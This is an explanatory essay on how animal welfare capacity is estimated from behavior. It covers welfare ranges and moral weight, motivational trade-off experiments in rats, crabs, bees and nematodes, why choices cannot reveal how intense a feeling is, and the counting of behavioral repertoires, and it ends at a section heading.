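# Behavior as a Measure of How Much Welfare an Animal Can Have

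## What welfare capacity is and why behavior is used to estimate it

An animal's capacity for welfare is how good or bad its life can get. Philosophers and animal scientists try to estimate it because people who want to reduce harm to animals have limited money, and the animals they might help differ enormously. For example, a laboratory might have enough money to make only one of three procedures gentler, where one injures rats, one injures honey bees, and one injures nematode worms. The laboratory can easily count the animals, but it would find it much harder to work out how much worse life gets for an injured worm and whether that loss is comparable to a rat's.

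The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, a honey bee has a little under a million, and a rat has around 200 million. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, call neuron counts unreliable for many purposes, which is a reason not to rely on them alone to compare how much welfare these animals can have.

A different approach starts largely from what animals do: whether they put up with pain to get food, how many distinct behaviors they have, how readily they drop a habit that no longer brings a reward, and whether they play. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charities and funders, began a large project of this kind in 2021, covering eleven farmed species from pigs to silkworms. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from its work.

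### Terms that come apart

Sentience here means the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. In *Animal sentience*, Browning and Birch (2022) note a broader use that covers any subjective experience. A creature that saw colors but never felt pleasure or displeasure would be sentient only in the broader sense. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, and it varies in degree. For example, a sprained wrist usually feels less bad than a broken femur.

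We can know that an animal is sentient without knowing how good or bad its experiences can be. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* describes two possibilities for honey bees, both of which assume that bees are sentient. The worst experience a bee can have might be about as bad as a person stubbing a toe, and the best about as good as eating a decent banana. Or an ordinary bee pain might be worse than the worst human migraine. The two possibilities differ in the bee's welfare range, which is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at a given time.

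Rethink Priorities defines capacity for welfare as welfare range multiplied by lifespan. If an animal has half a human's welfare range and lives for 10 years, a human who lives for 80 years has twice its range and eight times its lifespan, and therefore 16 times its capacity for welfare. At any given moment, though, the difference is only twofold. The range is more useful for most decisions, because they usually concern how much suffering to prevent over a fixed period.

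An animal's welfare capacity is different from how well the animal is actually doing. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach at most 10 on some scale and a human's can reach 100. A mouse at 9 is nearly as well off as a mouse can be, while a human at 10 is doing badly for a human but is still better off than the mouse.

Moral status concerns how much a given amount of an individual's welfare matters. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* contrasts the views of Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan. Singer gives mice and humans the same status because he thinks equal pains are equally bad whoever has them. He also thinks that a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse would, because the human remembers and anticipates more, so the two have equal status but different capacities for welfare. Kagan holds that a unit of welfare is worth more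 when it belongs to an individual of higher status, so on his view a human's pain could count for more than a mouse's even if the two felt exactly alike.

Moral weight is how much one individual's interests count against another's. Singer and Kagan could agree that a human has ten times the moral weight of a mouse, but for completely different reasons.

### From a welfare range to a moral weight

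*An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, from Rethink Priorities, makes four assumptions to get from a welfare range to a moral weight. The two most important are hedonism, the view that only experiences that feel good or bad make a life go better or worse, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Given both, an individual's moral weight is its capacity for welfare, which depends on its welfare range and its lifespan. Over a fixed period, lifespan no longer matters, so moral weight depends only on the range. Individuals are often compared to buckets that hold different amounts of water, with each liter counting the same whichever bucket it is in.

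Someone who rejects giving equal welfare equal weight across species has to multiply each animal's welfare by a further number for its status. Someone who rejects hedonism, and counts friendship or knowledge as good in themselves, will usually find a wider gap between humans and other animals. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* suggests that the gap widens about threefold, or tenfold to be cautious. At threefold, a chicken's welfare range would drop from a tenth of a human's to about 0.03. The estimate rests on a thought experiment about a man being tortured. His friendships and knowledge may be worth a great deal, but they do not bring him anywhere near a good state, so pleasure and pain must make up a large share of welfare. Some philosophers reject the idea that welfare capacity differs between species. Višak (2022), for example, argues that animals of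 different species have the same capacity, whatever their cognitive abilities.

Rethink Priorities illustrates welfare capacity with invented numbers for humans and chickens. In its example, a human's welfare can range from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, a tenth of the human range. An average hen in a conventional cage is halfway between neutral and her worst possible state, at −2.5. In a cage-free system she is a quarter of the way down, at −1.25, so her welfare is 1.25 units higher for as long as she lives there.

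To compare that with a benefit to people, a year of healthy human life counts as 50 units on this scale, because the top of the human range is defined as the average welfare of an average person in full health, not peak happiness. A year in the better system is therefore worth 1.25 ÷ 50, or 2.5% of a healthy human year. (Rethink Priorities mistakenly gives 2.25% at this step, but its final figure of 0.025 is right.) Moving 40 hens to the better system for a year would match one healthy year for one person.

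The example also assumes that both ranges are symmetrical around zero. Animals with ranges of the same size can differ considerably in how far their welfare can fall below zero. If the chicken's range ran from −9 to 1 instead, and the human's stayed the same, the chicken's would still be a tenth the size of the human's. But a quarter of its negative part would be 2.25 units, so the same reform would be worth 0.045 of a healthy year, nearly double the earlier figure.

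### Why nobody can measure intensity directly

The result of that calculation depends on the one-tenth. Researchers can at least ask people to rate their pain from 1 to 10, or to say how much they would pay to be rid of it. People exaggerate or understate their pain, but their answers are still evidence, and rats and bees can't provide evidence of that kind.

Brain activity is hard to use in place of behavior because neuroscientists do not yet agree on which processes make pain hurt, even in humans. One promising signal is gamma activity, a brain rhythm of 30 to 150 cycles per second. It varies with the pain that people report, and it appears to track pain in mice and rats too. But it gives no way to match a particular reading in a rat to one in a person, and it is of little use for a bee, let alone a worm.

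Outward signs of distress vary even between close relatives. Urinating and defecating in an unfamiliar place is scent-marking in mice but a sign of fear in rats. A difference in signs also need not mean a difference in feeling. Predators pick out injured prey, so prey animals have evolved to show little when they are hurt. They may have evolved to feel milder pain or to hide it better, and Rethink Priorities points out that pain behavior alone may not show which.

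Experiments that measure how much an animal will endure or give up for a reward do somewhat better. An experimenter can record how strong a shock a rat will tolerate, how much food it will forgo, or how many times it will press a lever, and so rank what matters to that rat. But the rat's ranking can't be compared with a bee's, because the two share no unit. Fischer and Sebo observe that different subjects may have different welfare ranges, so the simplest fix, giving every animal the same scale from −1 for its worst state to 1 for its best, could assume away the difference that needs measuring.

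The results of asking people for their considered judgment, instead of studying animals, are not encouraging because the answers vary so widely. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* collects several attempts. In a survey of 50 people by the blogger Scott Alexander, the median respondent equated one human with 500 chickens or 4,000 lobsters. When one of Alexander's readers repeated the exercise with 263 people, the answers were 25 chickens and 60 lobsters. In Rethink Priorities' own later survey of 490 people, many rated every animal as equal to a human, while others put animals quadrillions of times lower.

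Irrelevant facts can sway people's judgments about whether an animal can suffer. Fischer, in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, cites an experiment by Bratanova and colleagues (2011), who told participants about a marsupial from Papua New Guinea. Participants given a hint that people hunt it for food thought it less likely to be able to suffer.

### What good and bad feelings are for

The remaining option is to infer welfare capacity from the function of feelings. If feelings evolved, they presumably helped the animals that had them, and how well an animal performs that function may be evidence of how strong its feelings can get. Three accounts of the function dominate the discussion, and each gives a reason to study a different kind of behavior.

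Cutter and Tye (2011) take valence to represent what is good or bad for the animal. Pain in an injured leg represents that the leg is damaged and that using it will do harm, in a way that makes the animal rest it. On this account, evidence of greater welfare capacity would be responses that vary with the kind and severity of a threat, and a wide variety of states to respond with. But an animal that makes finer distinctions doesn't necessarily have stronger feelings. Fischer, using terms from Henry Shevlin, contrasts an "expansion" hypothesis, on which cognitive sophistication increases the range of intensity an animal can feel, with a "compression" hypothesis, on which it only adds finer distinctions within the same range. If the compression hypothesis is right, one animal might distinguish 99 grades of pain short of the worst and another only three, and the worst could be equally bad for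 both.

For Ginsburg and Jablonka (2019), valence is a common currency for making choices. A hungry animal near a predator has to weigh food against danger, and it can do so if both register as better or worse on a single scale. An animal that accepts a mild shock for rich food, refuses the same shock for poor food, and gives up on both as the shock gets stronger is behaving as though it had such a scale. How long the scale needs to be is less clear. Fischer suggests that this may depend on how many options an animal can hold in mind at once. In humans that number may be as low as four, which would limit how much longer the human scale needs to be than a chicken's.

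Damasio and Carvalho (2013) emphasize that feelings help animals learn. A painful burn keeps an animal away from the fire next time. On this account, the relevant behavior is learning, especially reversal learning, in which an animal must revise what it has learned when the rewarded and unrewarded options are swapped. But better learning could go with milder feelings, since a quick learner may need only a faint signal and a slow one a strong signal. Rethink Priorities raises this possibility and rightly calls it entirely speculative, but the assumption that better learners feel more is at least as speculative. Some researchers also expect short-lived animals to be less sensitive to pain because they have little time to use what it teaches them. A nematode, for example, lives for a few weeks.

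The same evolutionary reasoning puts loose limits on how extreme an animal's feelings can be. Feelings too faint to notice would not move an animal to do anything, and feelings that were always overwhelming would prevent it from doing anything else. Rethink Priorities therefore doubts the animal advocate Matt Ball's claim that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". It also doubts the opposite idea, explored by the essayist Brian Tomasik, that in a tiny brain a few active pain neurons might feel like the worst thing in the world.

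A defender of Ball could reply that only relative strength matters, since a faint pain can still take priority over a fainter one. Rethink Priorities answers that intensity and motivation normally rise and fall together, so anyone who thinks they have separated should explain how. This is reasonable, but the evidence for the link comes mostly from humans. The argument does rule out the most extreme guesses about bees, provided that bees feel anything at all.

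### Whether an animal feels, and how much

A paramecium is a single cell with no nervous system. When it meets acid or a strong salt solution, it backs up and swims off in another direction, and it may release tiny defensive threads. Hardly anyone concludes that the acid hurts it. Detecting and responding to something harmful is called nociception, and it can happen without felt pain.

Browning and Birch describe stronger evidence from rainbow trout. After researchers injected them with acetic acid, the fish rubbed their lips against the walls and floor of the tank. Fish exposed to harmful stimuli also ate less and were less careful to avoid predators. These effects go well beyond a local reflex, and morphine, which dulls conscious pain in other animals, greatly reduced them. But the biologist Marian Dawkins objects that welfare scientists move too quickly from showing that an animal is in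 an emotional state to concluding that it consciously feels that state, since some human emotion is unconscious.

Evidence of this sort bears on whether an animal is sentient. A marker is a trait that raises or lowers the probability of sentience. An indicator is a trait that bears on the size of the welfare range, given that the animal is sentient. Lip-rubbing by trout with sore lips is a marker, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a trout's worst pain is a tenth or nine-tenths as bad as a human's.

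Some traits are both markers of sentience and indicators of welfare range. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* notes that researchers often cite the capacity to make trade-offs as evidence of sentience, and that it also bears on welfare range insofar as it comes in degrees. Making any trade-offs at all is then a marker of sentience, and how elaborate those trade-offs are is an indicator of welfare range.

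Confusing the probability that an animal is sentient with the welfare range it would have if it were leads to errors. The simplest estimate multiplies the two. An animal with a 20% chance of sentience and a conditional range half the size of a human's gets 0.1, as does an animal that is certainly sentient and has a tenth of a human's range. Learning whether the first animal is sentient would change its estimate to 0 or 0.5, while the second animal's would stay at 0.1. For a rat, nearly all of the uncertainty is about the range, while for a worm, both the probability of sentience and the range are highly uncertain.

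## Trading pain against reward

A motivational trade-off is a flexible choice that balances conflicting motives, such as hunger against the wish to stay off a painful surface. Using such choices to estimate how much an animal can feel requires stronger assumptions than using them as evidence that it feels at all.

Many trade-offs in nature don't involve an individual animal weighing its options. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) give the example of chickadee populations in harsher climates, where natural selection seems to have produced better spatial memory at the expense of cognitive flexibility.

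Parasitoid wasps are a harder case because they do make decisions on the spot. These wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, and a wasp must decide when to leave one patch of hosts to look for another. If she leaves too early, she wastes good hosts, and if she stays too long, she misses better patches. In some species, wasps seem to leave with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met in the patch. On average, this rule comes close to the best balance, but a wasp can follow it without representing what she gains or loses by staying, let alone feeling it.

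A trade-off counts as motivational only if the animal itself weighs the noxious stimulus against the reward at the time, and this weighing helps produce the behavior. This is hard to establish by watching the animal, because a well-tuned rule can produce the same average behavior as real weighing. Experimenters therefore vary the noxious stimulus and the reward separately, and some also test whether the animal relies on what it has learned.

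### Rats in the cold

In the 1980s and 1990s the physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues made rats endure cold to get food or drink. In an early experiment, rats that had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food made fewer trips and ate larger meals. *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l'aliment sur le comportement alimentaire* (Swiergiel and Cabanac, 1988) describes harsher conditions, in which seven rats could feed for only two hours a day, at −15 °C. Rats with free access to food tend to eat less of it when it is richer in energy, but these rats ate the same mass whatever its energy content. Harsh conditions may stop a rat from adjusting to things that would otherwise affect its choices.

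The most informative of these experiments, by Balasko and Cabanac, used thirsty rats that had to go through a tunnel to reach a liquid sweetened with saccharine. The rats drank more with each increase in the tunnel's warmth and each increase in the liquid's sweetness. Balasko and Cabanac could therefore plot the amount drunk as a surface over temperature and sweetness, which predicted how much a rat would drink at a combination it had not met before. Much earlier experiments on shock and eating had found abrupt cut-offs, where the animal stopped responding to the food. The smooth surface looks more like the result of rats weighing temperature against sweetness.

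Cabanac argued that the rats weighed cold against sweetness in a common currency of feeling. On his account, the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and a rat kept drinking as long as the experience felt good on balance.

Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, provide the best evidence that rats have a common currency of some kind. They placed electrodes in a part of the rat brain where stimulation is so rewarding that rats will work for it frantically, even if they miss their only meal of the day. The rat could touch one spout for a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth, or another for a train of electrical pulses. A tube drained the sugar from its stomach so that it never got full. When sugar was available, one rat turned down trains of 34 and 38 pulses that it would otherwise have worked for. It was therefore comparing the two rewards rather than accepting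 any stimulation above a threshold.

The rat could also add the values of the two rewards. When Shizgal and Conover offered sugar together with a train of 43 pulses, which the rat valued about as much as the sugar, the competing stimulation had to rise from 48 pulses to 68 before the rat would give up the combination. The rat could hardly have done this unless its brain represented both rewards on one scale, but that scale need not consist of feelings. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, Cabanac's proposal explains such choices without demonstrating that each one involves conscious pleasure.

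### Crabs and bees

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. Robert Elwood and his colleagues gave crabs either a preferred or a less preferred kind, fitted to shock the abdomen. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the voltage started low and rose slowly. The crabs first flinched at the same voltage in both kinds of shell, but they left the less preferred kind at a lower voltage, so leaving looked like a decision rather than a reflex like the flinch. In the other version, each crab received ten shocks of the same strength, 20 seconds apart, and more crabs left the less preferred shells.

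*Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* reports that hermit crabs were also less likely to leave their shells when the water smelled of a predator. Fish similarly weigh shock against food or the company of another fish. The hermit crabs stand out for how long the effects last. Shocked crabs tended the injured area, and for 24 hours afterwards they were more willing to investigate other shells and move into them.

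Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, tested 60 shore crabs, which hide under rocks by day. They placed each crab alone in a tank with a dark shelter at one end, under either dim or bright light, for 20 two-minute trials. Depending on its group, the crab received no shock, a 6-volt shock or a 12-volt shock whenever it entered the shelter.

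Almost every crab entered the shelter on the first trial. Over later trials, crabs in bright light still used it often, though less so when the shock was stronger, while crabs in dim light soon used it much less. We should expect this if crabs put up with shocks to escape bright light. But even crabs that were never shocked came to avoid the shelter in dim light. Barr and Elwood suggest that handling may have deterred them, since an experimenter picked up every crab after each trial, and being lifted out of a dark shelter may be especially stressful. Some of the difference between dim and bright light therefore does not come from weighing shock against light.

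Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, studied 41 bees from eight colonies. Each bee foraged alone among four feeders. Two feeders of one color always held a 40% sugar solution, and two of another color held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. All the feeders were at room temperature at first. Then the experimenters heated the two that always held 40% to 55 °C, hot enough to be harmful.

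When all four feeders held 40% sugar, the bees made half of their feeding visits to the feeders that were later heated, and 30% once those feeders were hot. Brown and Birch say that bees in this situation overwhelmingly chose the cool feeder, which overstates a 70–30 split. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees fed from the hot ones. A trade-off would mean that heat made the bees respond more strongly to what the alternative offered. The evidence for this is modest (p = 0.039, 32 bees). Every bee also went through the unheated stage first, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of heat from the effect of experience.

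The experiment is valuable because the bees relied on memory. A bee cannot detect the concentration of unscented sugar without tasting it. Bees landed on feeders without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, so they had learned to go by color or position. In a follow-up that Brown and Birch describe, the test feeders held no sugar, and bees still landed on them in the same pattern. That follow-up used only ten bees, and other laboratories have not extensively replicated several of the trade-off findings.

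### How a worm weighs food against danger

The nematode *C. elegans* makes trade-offs too. Experimenters put a harmful barrier of copper ions or concentrated fructose between the worms and a source of diacetyl, an odor that usually signals food. More worms cross when the odor is stronger or the barrier is weaker. Worms are more likely to cross after a few hours without food, and earlier encounters with harmful stimuli also change their behavior.

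In the fructose version, the worm detects the odor with one pair of neurons, AWA, and the fructose with another pair, ASH. Both pairs send signals to interneurons, the cells that link sensing to movement, where the odor signal favors going forward and the fructose signal favors backing up or turning away. The worm in effect adds the two signals, weighting each by the strength of its connections. In some decisions of this type, only three neurons matter, two that sense and one that receives both signals.

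We can write this as a simple rule in which the worm goes forward when *a* × odor is greater than *b* × fructose. Hunger changes the weights. In a well-fed worm, a neuron called RIM releases the chemical tyramine, which strengthens the signal from ASH. Going without food suppresses this loop, so *b* falls. Other signals can make the neurons that detect food odors more sensitive, which raises *a*. Suppose the odor has a strength of 3, the fructose has a strength of 4, and both weights are 1 in a fed worm. The worm turns back because 3 is less than 4. If hunger halves *b*, the fructose side falls to 2 and the worm crosses.

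Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, trace a similar circuit for octanol, an odor that worms avoid. Hungry worms take longer than fed worms to stop when they meet it. When researchers destroyed ASH, worms ignored dilute octanol whether or not they were hungry. When researchers activated ASH directly, fed and hungry worms backed away equally, so the adjustment for hunger had to involve other cells. Some of it comes from AWC, a pair of neurons that respond to food odors, and some from serotonin, which other neurons release when the worm feeds. ASH and AWC both send signals to an interneuron called AIB, and when researchers destroyed AIB, hungry worms stopped as fast as fed ones. AIB acts on RIM and on AVA, and worms with AVA silenced cannot reverse.

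Zalucki and colleagues supposed that worms are sentient and asked which neurons would produce the experience behind the trade-off. They found a circuit that resembles the stretch reflex circuit in the mammalian spinal cord, and a spinal cord cut off from the brain feels nothing. They concluded that motivational trade-offs are not a criterion for subjective experience in worms.

The comparison shows that a circuit of this shape can work without feeling. This weakens the argument from trade-offs to sentience, which assumes that an animal needs feelings to make trade-offs. The worm may still have feelings, since this circuit is part of its brain, while the spinal cord is a small part of a human nervous system.

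The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs argues that the worm's choice between hunger and the risk of drying out reduces to a single inhibitory synapse, a connection through which one neuron quiets another. In courting fruit flies, rising dopamine gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so a fly that carries on despite danger may not have weighed the danger against the chance to mate. Brembs expects that, as biologists work out more circuits, other behavioral criteria for sentience could be undermined in the same way. But a known mechanism doesn't by itself show that a behavior is unfelt, because human choices have mechanisms too. The objection works only if the worm's mechanism is of a kind that makes feeling unlikely.

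Even a choice that fits an economic model can have a simple cause. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) studied effort discounting, the tendency to value a reward less when it takes more work to get. They used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments, which are harder for worms to eat. Worms raised on the filaments stored less fat than worms raised on normal bacteria, although the nutrients were the same and the worms' throats pumped at the same rate.

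Millet and colleagues then gave worms a small maze with normal bacteria in one arm and elongated bacteria in the other. At equal density the worms slightly preferred the normal food, scoring 0.10 on an index from −1 to 1. They preferred the elongated food when it was twice as dense, scoring −0.17. When it was one and a half times as dense, they showed no reliable preference, so the extra effort had reduced the elongated food's value to 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds, of the normal food's. The worms were also indifferent between normal food at a density of 2 and elongated food at 3, and between 0.5 and 0.75, as they should be if that factor is constant.

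The prediction is impressive, but the worms may never have compared the two arms. When Millet and colleagues filmed individual worms on a single patch, the worms left elongated bacteria more often than normal bacteria and came back to both at the same rate. A worm that leaves poor patches more readily will spend more time on good ones, much as a wasp can divide her time well by following a rule. Worms without one type of dopamine receptor showed no preference.

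### Whether a trade-off is evidence of feeling

Brown and Birch do not think that worms discredit the whole approach. Nobody knows that worms feel nothing, so a worm that passes a test for sentience does not prove the test wrong. Their main reply is that a trade-off is better evidence of sentience when the animal combines many kinds of information to evaluate things in the world around it. A worm is attracted to diacetyl itself, which is not food, and there is no sign that it represents the food behind the smell. A hermit crab takes account of a shell's size, weight, fit and color, using sight, touch or memory, and also of its own fatigue and the kinds of predator nearby. Bees learn that an arbitrary color goes with heat or sugar. Their view is plausible, but it assumes that representing the world has something to do with feeling, and not everyone will accept that.

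Another criticism is that nobody has shown that motivational trade-offs require conscious experience, even in humans. Brains combine a lot of information unconsciously, for example to control posture. Vision researchers can compare images that people consciously see with images that affect them without being seen. It is unclear whether anyone has tried a similar comparison for trade-offs, partly because researchers have no reliable way to separate conscious feelings from unconscious ones. Researchers also don't know whether the species that make trade-offs are the ones that pass other tests, such as reversal learning.

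Brown and Birch reply that researchers should fill these gaps rather than give up on trade-offs. They say the experiments already refute the view that insects are reflex machines. But they admit that refuting poorly informed skeptics is different from giving a well-informed neutral person strong evidence of pain, and by the second standard the criticism mostly stands.

The remaining criticism is that pain can make trade-offs harder. Brown argued in an earlier commentary that pain may capture attention and shut out competing needs instead of helping an animal compare them. In experiments, people in pain do worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at judging whether a letter on a screen matches the one shown two letters earlier. They also take more risks and care more about immediate rewards. Someone deciding whether to have an operation might well think more clearly if they were not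 in pain and knew about the problem only from a scan.

A possible reply is that there are two ways to make a trade-off. One is careful deliberation, which suffers when we are in pain. The other is much older and may consist of being driven by feelings. If invertebrates cannot deliberate, feelings might be their only way to balance food against injury. The worm's circuit shows that there is another way, however. Brown and Birch give a fuller answer by listing seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, four of which involve sentience.

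| Mechanism | How the animal comes to choose | Involves sentience? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers how the options feel, along with other information, and decides explicitly | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels, remembers or imagines several good and bad experiences together, and their relative strength determines what it does | Yes |
| Attention capture | Signals compete before reaching consciousness, and it feels only the winner, which drives action immediately | Yes |
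| Affectively learned habits | Past pleasures and pains have trained a habit, and it may feel nothing when it chooses | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | Unconscious states suppress one another, as hunger suppresses the worm's response to danger | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | A reward signal that it never feels has trained a habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | It follows an inborn rule, as the wasp does | No |

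Several of these could operate in the same animal, and the bee experiment does not separate them. A bee that lands on the hot pink feeder might be remembering the sugar with pleasure, or following a habit trained by an unfelt reward signal. Brown and Birch suggest looking at how the exchange rate shifts. If a pain that the bee feels now holds its attention more than a remembered one, the bee should need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to land on it. That result would be suggestive but not conclusive, since people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

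Brown and Birch judge that the trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of the features that make feeling more likely, and that the trade-offs in nematodes have none. They count the trade-offs in the first five groups as some evidence of sentience, but far from conclusive.

### Why choices do not show how strong a feeling is

Suppose that bees are sentient, and that they choose between feeders by how good or bad each one feels. Their choices still wouldn't tell us how large their welfare range is. Let *s* be the pleasure a bee gets from each unit of extra sugar and *p* the pain it gets from each unit of heat. The bee accepts the hot feeder when

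*s* × sugar > *p* × heat.

Multiplying *s* and *p* by the same positive number doesn't change the bee's choices, because both sides grow in proportion. For example, suppose a bee has *s* = 2 and *p* = 3, and a feeder has 2 units of heat. The heat causes 6 units of pain, so the bee accepts the feeder for 4 units of extra sugar, a reward of 8, and refuses it for 2 units, a reward of 4. A bee with *s* = 200 and *p* = 300 feels 600 units of pain at the same feeder, a hundred times as much. It also accepts 4 units of sugar and refuses 2, so no experiment on these choices could tell the two bees apart.

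The problem remains even if pleasure and pain don't increase in straight lines. Whatever curves the bee's pleasure from sugar and pain from heat follow, we can stretch both by the same factor without changing any of its choices. The same is true if we add hunger, predators or brain stimulation, because we can stretch their effects by that factor too. More experiments would only tell us more precisely how the bee trades these things against each other.

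The experiments on rats and worms do not show how intensely the animals feel. Shizgal and Conover could express the value of sugar in pulses of stimulation, but they could not measure how good a pulse feels. Millet and colleagues' factor of two-thirds would be the same whether worms enjoyed their food intensely, faintly or not at all. For the same reason, Matt Ball's view that insects have only the faintest feelings remains possible. Alonso and Schuck-Paim still list how intensely a species can feel as one of two major unsolved problems in comparing animals' capacity to feel.

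Trade-offs are more useful for comparing states within one animal. If the choices of the caged hen in the previous section could be extended to include her worst possible state, they might show that living in her cage is half as bad as that state. But they could not show that her welfare range is a tenth of a human's, because a hen with a range as large as a human's, and all her states scaled up in proportion, would make the same choices.

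### Counting the differences an animal can notice

One reply is to use the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change an animal can reliably detect, as a natural unit of feeling. If each such step is the same amount of feeling in every animal, a species with 200 steps between its worst state and its best would have twice the range of feeling of a species with 100.

The idea has some appeal because animals seem to differ in how finely they evaluate things. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* treats this as one way conscious experience can vary between species. Some animals may constantly evaluate small changes in themselves and their surroundings, as humans do, while others respond only to larger changes.

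Counting steps also seems to escape the scaling problem, because real choices are inconsistent. Suppose a hot feeder is better for a bee than a cool one by 1 unit of feeling, and the random error in the bee's judgment has a typical size of 2 units. If the errors follow a bell curve, the bee will choose the hot feeder about 69% of the time. If its feelings were ten times stronger and the error stayed the same, the advantage would be 10 units and the bee would choose the hot feeder nearly every time. Stronger feelings would then lead to more consistent choices and finer distinctions.

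But we have no reason to hold the error fixed. If it is also ten times larger, at 20 units, the bee again chooses the hot feeder 69% of the time. We can use choices to measure how large a bee's feelings are relative to the noise in its own judgments, and the number of noticeable steps is a measurement in those units. To compare a bee with a rat, we would have to assume that a barely noticeable difference feels equally large to both, which is itself the kind of comparison between species we were trying to make. If the compression hypothesis is right, this assumption is false, because finer distinctions then come without a wider range of feeling.

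Experimenters would also have to make sure they were counting steps of feeling. We can tell apart many shades of gray without liking one more than another, and a bee might be able to taste the difference between two sugar solutions that it enjoys equally. A preference test avoids this problem, but we can learn little about any one animal from the smoothness of a group's results. The worms' group response to food density in Millet and colleagues' maze was finely graded because each worm came and went partly at random. The group's average could change smoothly even if each worm had only a few levels of response.

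The count might be useful if neuroscientists found that noise in valuation is the same size, in units of feeling, across different nervous systems. To find this out, they would need a way to measure feeling that did not already depend on choices.

### How far pain disrupts other tasks

Another reply starts from Brown's observation that pain takes over attention. Perhaps we can tell how intense a pain is from how much it interferes with whatever else the animal is doing. In humans, pain disrupts unrelated tasks, and in some studies the threat of greater pain increases the disruption. The philosopher Jorge Morales, whose work Brown and Birch cite, gives attention a central role in his account of how intense experiences are. An experimenter could train rats and bees on a task, apply something painful, and compare how much their performance drops.

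Measuring how much pain disrupts a task doesn't require the animal to trade pain for a reward, but it has the same scaling problem. Suppose a pain pulls on an animal's attention with a strength of 6 and the task with a strength of 2, so the pain takes three-quarters of the animal's attention. If the strengths were 600 and 200, the pain would still take three-quarters. A large disruption therefore shows that the pain is strong compared with the animal's interest in the task, but not how strong either is.

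If a feeling's intensity were just the share of attention it takes, intensities would be comparable across species, since three-quarters is the same share in a rat and a bee. But this would erase most of the differences between species that welfare ranges are supposed to capture, because any animal whose worst pain takes all its attention would have a worst pain as intense as ours. Nematodes might be such animals, if they feel anything, since they speed up and ignore food for a while after an electric shock.

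Disruption is also a poor guide to how bad something feels. A slight preference for one coffee cup over another can direct a person's attention, and an unexpected image can draw it without being pleasant or unpleasant. A strong enough motive can also hide serious pain. Barr and Elwood describe experiments on chickens in which researchers injected a joint with a substance that mimics gout. The birds limped, sat down and stood on one leg. But after 16 hours without food, they fed for a long time and showed hardly any sign of pain. Hunger may have dulled the pain or only overridden its effects on behavior. An experimenter who tested only the hungry birds and measured how much the injection disrupted their feeding would have concluded that it barely hurt.

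## Counting an animal's distinct behaviors

An animal's choices show how it ranks its options, but not how strongly it feels about them. Another possible indicator is the size of its behavioral repertoire, the number of distinct things it does. An animal that does more kinds of things may need more kinds of feelings to guide it, and more kinds of feelings may mean a wider welfare range.

To count an animal's distinct behaviors, an observer can watch it and list them, or software can sort its recorded movement into recurring states.

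### Watching and listing

An ethogram is a written catalogue of an animal's behaviors. Wilson and Fagen (1974), in *On the Estimation of Total Behavioral Repertories in Ants*, made one for workers of the ant *Leptothorax curvispinosus*. They kept colonies of 20 to 100 workers in glass tubes and scanned back and forth across each colony under a microscope, noting every act. In 51 hours they recorded 1,962 acts of 27 kinds. Self-grooming made up 24% of the acts and licking larvae 18%, while workers carried a live nestmate only about three times.

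An observer can't be sure that such a list is complete, but can use the frequencies to estimate how many behaviors are missing. If many kinds of behavior have turned up only once or twice, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. Wilson and Fagen fitted a standard statistical curve to the ants' frequencies and estimated a full repertoire of 29 kinds, with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 35. They put the chance that the next act would be of a new kind at about 1 in 2,000. At their rate of recording, they could expect to wait another 52 hours to see one.

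For comparison, Wilson and Fagen cite lists of 111 behaviors in playing children and 120 in rhesus monkeys. The monkey list was probably less complete, because many of the behaviors on it had still been seen only rarely. They guessed that an ant's brain is too small to store responses that it seldom uses.

Later writers have rated insects' repertoires more highly. Chittka and Rossi (2022) write in *Social cognition in insects* that the repertoires of social insects match or exceed those of many mammals. According to *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*, a large mammal's brain can be a million times the size of an insect's without giving it a much bigger repertoire. Chittka and Niven (2009) attribute this partly to large animals' need for larger neurons in *Are bigger brains better?*. Bigger brains also contain more copies of the same circuits, which give finer perception and more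 storage but probably few new kinds of behavior.

Mark Changizi collected ethograms from the mid-twentieth century and found that, among mammals, the number of behaviors rises with brain size relative to body size. It does not rise with absolute brain size, as he reports in *Neuroscientist's Embarrassment* (Changizi, 2010). This is some evidence that the counts measure something real, since careless listing alone would not produce such a pattern. But differences in how long researchers watched each species might also produce it. Wilson and Fagen mention that studies of a single bird species commonly last hundreds of hours, while a few primate projects have taken a thousand or more. Primates have large brains for their bodies, so their longer lists may come partly from longer observation.

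### Sorting movement with software

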